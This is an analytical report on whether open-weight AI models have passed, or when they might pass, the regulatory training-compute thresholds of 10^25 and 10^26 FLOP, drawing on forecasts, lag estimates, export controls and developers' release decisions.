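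The K2 Team also compares its flagship with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines' Inkling, each with 40 to 55 billion active parameters. As with Mistral Large 4, it is uncertain where they fall relative to the compute thresholds.

### How much developers disclose

In October 2026, Islam and Zaman's *What Carries Forward?* checked what developers had published about the pretraining of 41 models, or groups of models, from 17 families. It used 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI developers. Only two of the 41 entries met the criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run.

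Weights were available for all 41. For 14 of them, the developer also released training code and information about the data; for the other 27, it published little besides the weights. Only two of the 41 met the compute criterion, both from the group of 14. One was OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. Its successor, OLMo 3, did not meet the criterion.

A model can fail this criterion and still be counted, because the criterion requires the developer both to give a compute figure and to explain how it measured or estimated it. Llama 3.1 failed because Meta doesn't explain its method, although the figure it states, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, matches the formula's result. Of the 41 entries, 37 met the criterion for the amount of training data, including 23 of the 27 with little beyond weights. Outsiders can estimate compute from the amount of training data and the parameter count, which they can get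 from the weights.

The data criterion requires only one significant figure, which isn't always enough for a precise estimate. Rounded to one figure, "30 trillion tokens" could mean anything from 25 to 35 trillion, an error of up to 17%. That wouldn't change which side of the threshold Kimi K2 falls on, but it is much larger than the 3% gap between the basic estimate for V4-Pro and the threshold.

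The sample probably also makes the field look better than it is. Islam and Zaman included almost only models with a technical report and stopped searching at the end of August 2026. They didn't include Moonshot's or Z.ai's models (the "K2" in their list is an earlier model from the K2 Team). They did include DeepSeek, whose score fell from 6 out of 24 for its early models to 3 for V4-Flash. ChatGPT drafted the scores and both authors checked them, but the second author worked from the first's records, so the second check was not independent.

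Any count of open models above 10^25 FLOP therefore depends almost entirely on outsiders' calculations. These are reliable for models well away from the threshold, but token counts are missing for some models, including K3 and Mistral Large 4, which are among the releases most likely to have crossed it.

### Grok-2 and Grok-3

A developer can also add to the count of open-weight models by releasing the weights of an older model. In August 2025, xAI did this with Grok-2, a 2024 model whose training compute Epoch AI had estimated at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

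The weights make it possible to check that estimate. Grok-2 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 270 billion parameters, roughly 115 billion of them active, so it would need 14.5 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 43 trillion to reach 3 × 10^25. Training it on as much data as Llama 3.1 405B, which came out a few weeks earlier, would have taken about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok-2 is probably above the European threshold, but Epoch AI's figure looks high.

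Five open-weight training runs were probably above 10^25 FLOP on 5 December 2026, counting each run once: those of the three models on Epoch AI's list, Grok-2 and Kimi K3. Including the compute that the formula omits would add DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a sixth. Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open and a few others could raise the number further.

When xAI released the weights of Grok-2, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that those of Grok-3 would follow in about six months, around February 2026. There is no sign that this has happened. Grok-3 is absent from Lambert's timeline and Artificial Analysis' table. Neither list is complete (Lambert's also omits Grok-2), but the release of such a large model would have been hard to miss.

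Grok-3 is an older model, but by releasing its weights, xAI could put an open-weight model above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP without any new training. Epoch AI's latest estimate of Grok-3's training compute is 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if that estimate were three times too high, the true figure would still be above 10^26.

### Whether any open model has passed 10^26

As of 5 December 2026, no open-weight model is known to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The highest well-supported figure is still 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024.

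A model trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 417 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 FLOP. The most in Artificial Analysis' table is 104 billion. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo are harder to rule out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) includes Ergo among the open releases as of 3 December. Meta and Amazon could both afford a 10^26 FLOP training run, but nothing public indicates that either model came from one.

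The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which could in principle take a smaller model over the threshold. For K3, this extra compute can be roughly estimated. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated environments in which the model tries out tasks, for training and evaluation. Generating a token and then learning from it takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter. If each sandbox hosted one attempt of 100,000 tokens and Moonshot trained on all of them, reinforcement learning would have taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the central estimate for K3's main run. To raise K3's total from that central estimate to 10^26 FLOP, each attempt would have to average almost 2 million tokens, nearly twice what the model can process at once.

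## Projections of when open-weight models pass 10^26 FLOP

In spring 2025, two groups forecast how many AI models would exceed the legal thresholds in the following years. Neither forecast separates open from closed models, so neither gives a date for the first open-weight model above 10^26 FLOP. Estimates of that date have to rely on past open releases, and they vary widely.

### Two forecasts of model counts

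Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run of each year. The compute for that run depends on how much the developer spends on the chip cluster, how many FLOP per second each dollar buys and how long the run lasts. In the median scenario, spending on the largest cluster triples each year and reaches $200 billion in 2030. The FLOP per second that each dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, and runs gradually lengthen from 100 days. This roughly continues the historical trend, in which the compute used in the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year.

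Epoch AI then modeled how the year's other models fall below the largest one. It expressed the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 relative to the largest run, and adjusted the top of this distribution to match the number of models it expected near the frontier. It then drew a year's worth of models at random from the distribution and counted those above each threshold.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts instead from the world's total compute for AI. It assumes that this total will grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It gives the largest model between 5% and 50% of the training compute. It divides the rest among other models using a pattern in data from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's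 largest.

The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP are similar at first and then diverge:

| Date | Epoch AI: median (conservative to aggressive scenario) | Kumar and Manning: median (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2026 | 10 | 7 (3 to 11) |
| Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Start of 2028 | 80 | 47 (27 to 81) |
| Start of 2029 | Not stated | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030 | 235 (61 to 528) | Not covered |

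In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster stops growing at $30 billion, and about three models a year come near the frontier. In its aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, and more than 50 models a year come near the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 (51 to 119) and 165 by the end of 2028 (103 to 306).

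Kumar and Manning's intervals contain every past count they checked, but the years they checked, 2020 to 2023, were also in the data they fitted the model to. This is weaker support for the model than a test on years left out of the fit would be.

Actual counts are too incomplete to test the forecasts properly. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP was already within Kumar and Manning's range of 32 to 64 for the end of that year. For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's May 2026 table puts three models above the threshold (Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4), well short of the seven to ten that the forecasts give for the start of 2026. However, the table has no compute estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or most other recent closed models, so the true number could easily be in line with the forecasts. Some leading models may also fall below the threshold, as the estimate for GPT-5,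 though speculative, is only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The open-weight share of models on the mid-2025 list was unlikely to hold above 10^26 FLOP. Three of the 33 models on that list were open, and all three were within a factor of four of 10^25 FLOP, while the largest closed models were far above it. If the share did hold, two or three of the 24 to 30 models projected to exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 would be open-weight. No open-weight model above 10^26 FLOP is known so far.

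### The compute lag

Another approach is to measure how long open models took to reach a given level of training compute after closed models did, and to assume the same delay at 10^26 FLOP.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* projected that a model would first exceed 10^26 FLOP that year or the next. The first to do so in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, also above 10^26, in the same month, so the date doesn't depend on the estimate for Grok-3 alone.

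The usual reference point for open models is Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It came out in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. If the same lag held for Grok-3, an open-weight model would match its training compute in June 2026.

No open-weight model was known to have passed 10^26 FLOP by the predicted date of June 2026, or by 5 December, when the wait had reached almost 22 months. Kimi K3, released in July, was probably trained with a fifth of that compute.

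The 16-month lag was never a stable figure. It depends heavily on the level of compute at which one measures it:

| Level (FLOP) | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag | Same lag after Grok-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8 × 10^24 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 6 months | August 2025 |
| 1.0 × 10^25 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Nemotron-4 340B, June 2024 | 15 months | May 2026 |
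| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | June 2026 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 7 months | September 2025 |
| 5.0 × 10^25 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | None known | At least 36 months | February 2028 or later |

The last row matters most. Google's Gemini Ultra took an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only about a third more than Llama 3.1 405B, and three years later no open-weight model is known to have matched it. An average lag calculated only from levels that open models have already reached would omit this case and so be too short.

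### Extending the growth of open models

The alternative is to extrapolate from open models alone. Each row in this table calculates a growth rate from two releases and assumes that it continues. The table uses the central guess of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for Kimi K3.

| First release | Second release | Growth per year | Date of reaching 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-180B, September 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 14-fold | December 2024 |
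| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 6-fold | June 2027 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3-fold | December 2027 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 2-fold | March 2029 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Negative | Never |

The first line's projection has already proved wrong. It joins models from two developers with very different budgets, and Meta then stopped releasing dense models of that size. The last line also fails, because it treats Meta's one very large run as the start of a trend. The middle three lines follow Chinese developers, who have made most of the leading open-weight models since 2025. These lines pass 10^26 FLOP between mid-2027 and early 2029.

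Even these projections are uncertain, because two of the three depend on K3's unknown token count. The line from DeepSeek-V3 through K3 reaches 10^26 FLOP in August 2027 if training K3 took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but not until late 2029 if it took 1.0 × 10^25.

The model needed to meet the mid-2027 date seems plausible. K3 has 3.25 times as many active parameters as K2. Another increase by the same factor would give a model with about 340 billion active parameters, which would reach 10^26 FLOP after training on about 49 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion.

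All these dates are for new training runs by Chinese developers. An American company with more chips could pass 10^26 FLOP sooner, if Meta or Amazon hasn't already.

### Why the capability lag gives no date

Most published figures for the lag between open and closed models measure how long open models take to match the test scores of the best closed ones. These capability lags are much shorter than the lag in training compute, and adding one to Grok-3's release date would put open-weight models past 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

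Open models' lags in performance and training compute used to be similar. In November 2024, Time reported on an Epoch AI study that found open models about a year behind in performance. Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, the same as its compute lag, and used almost twice as much compute as GPT-4. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the lag ranged from 5 to 22 months across tasks.

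Since then, open models have kept up in capability but not in compute. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average was four months from January to May 2026. The lag is longer on some skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, it found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

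*How far behind are open models?* measured how long open models took to match closed ones on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 reached them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The latest lag was four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. Faulty hosting may explain part of that difference, because testers often run open models through outside companies to keep the questions private, and some of those services make the models perform slightly worse.

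Sources also disagree about whether the lag between open and closed models is growing. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and had grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which relies on Artificial Analysis' index, found that it peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, estimated a steady lag of about 6 months.

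None of these estimates can show when open models will pass a compute threshold, because open models can match a closed model's scores with far less compute. Grok 4, released in July 2025, has an estimated training compute of 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP and scores 147 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference is too small to say which model is better, so the open model caught up in under seven months with about 1/86 of the compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it were 30 times too high, Grok 4 would have used almost three times as much compute as K2.5.

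Better training methods explain much of this. Epoch AI's forecast cites published estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, a developer in December 2026 could match a typical 10^26 FLOP model of February 2025 with between 5 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3's training compute is probably within that range. Open developers could therefore stay a few months behind the best closed models for years without releasing a model above 10^26 FLOP.

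### Compute and money

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, more than twice the hours Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. Buying them would cost $0.7 to $1.4 billion at the $24,000 to $48,000 per chip that Epoch AI's forecast assumes, including servers and networking. Using 8-bit arithmetic could halve the number of chips needed.

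The largest technology companies could easily afford this, but most developers of leading open models have far less money. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers also use only part of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on experiments than on final runs, so a company would need a total budget well above the cost of the run.

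Serving customers takes chips too. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights eases this problem, because other companies can then run the model on their own hardware.

### Export controls

US export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Moonshot's disclosures about K3 point to Nvidia chips made to comply with the controls and to chips from another, unnamed supplier (Tom's Hardware, *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*).

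Chinese developers could also rent more powerful chips in data centres abroad, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced AI chips need a licence if they are for data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. K2, K2.5 and K3 came out about six months apart. If each new release still brought the same increase in compute but took twice as long, the trend from K2 to K3 would reach 10^26 FLOP in spring 2028 instead of June 2027. Even that date may be too early, since a company with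 fewer chips might also have to make its models smaller.

The rule does not constrain Meta, Amazon, Nvidia or xAI in the same way, so it raises the chance that the first open-weight model above 10^26 FLOP will be American. China could eventually make up some of the shortfall with its own chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the capability gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years.

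### More efficient training

More efficient training lets developers put off a larger run. Moonshot claims that K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's. If so, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would perform like one of 5 × 10^25 FLOP with K2's methods. Developers can also train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI roughly guesses that this could reduce the compute a compute-poor developer needs by a factor of several, but probably not by the full factor of ten that separates it from the leading companies.

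If that is right, open developers can't reach the frontier through efficiency alone, so they still have a reason to train larger models. Moonshot's criticism of open developers for neglecting pretraining is consistent with this conclusion.

### Decisions to open or close weights

A model above 10^26 FLOP counts only if its developer publishes the weights, and developers have switched both from open to closed releases and from closed to open. Alibaba has published the weights of many smaller Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, only through its own service. Qwen3-Max has an estimated training compute of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would probably have been another open-weight model above the European threshold if Alibaba had published its weights. Baidu did the opposite and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after the success of DeepSeek-R1. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published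 an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, six months before Muse Spark Open.

Governments could also intervene. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the US government had debated a ban on open models and decided against it.

Open-weight models would pass 10^26 FLOP soonest if xAI published Grok-3's weights, a plan that Elon Musk confirmed in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). If that happened in December 2026, the compute lag at 10^26 FLOP would be 22 months. Grok-3 would be the first open-weight model above the American threshold, though many smaller open models already outperform it.
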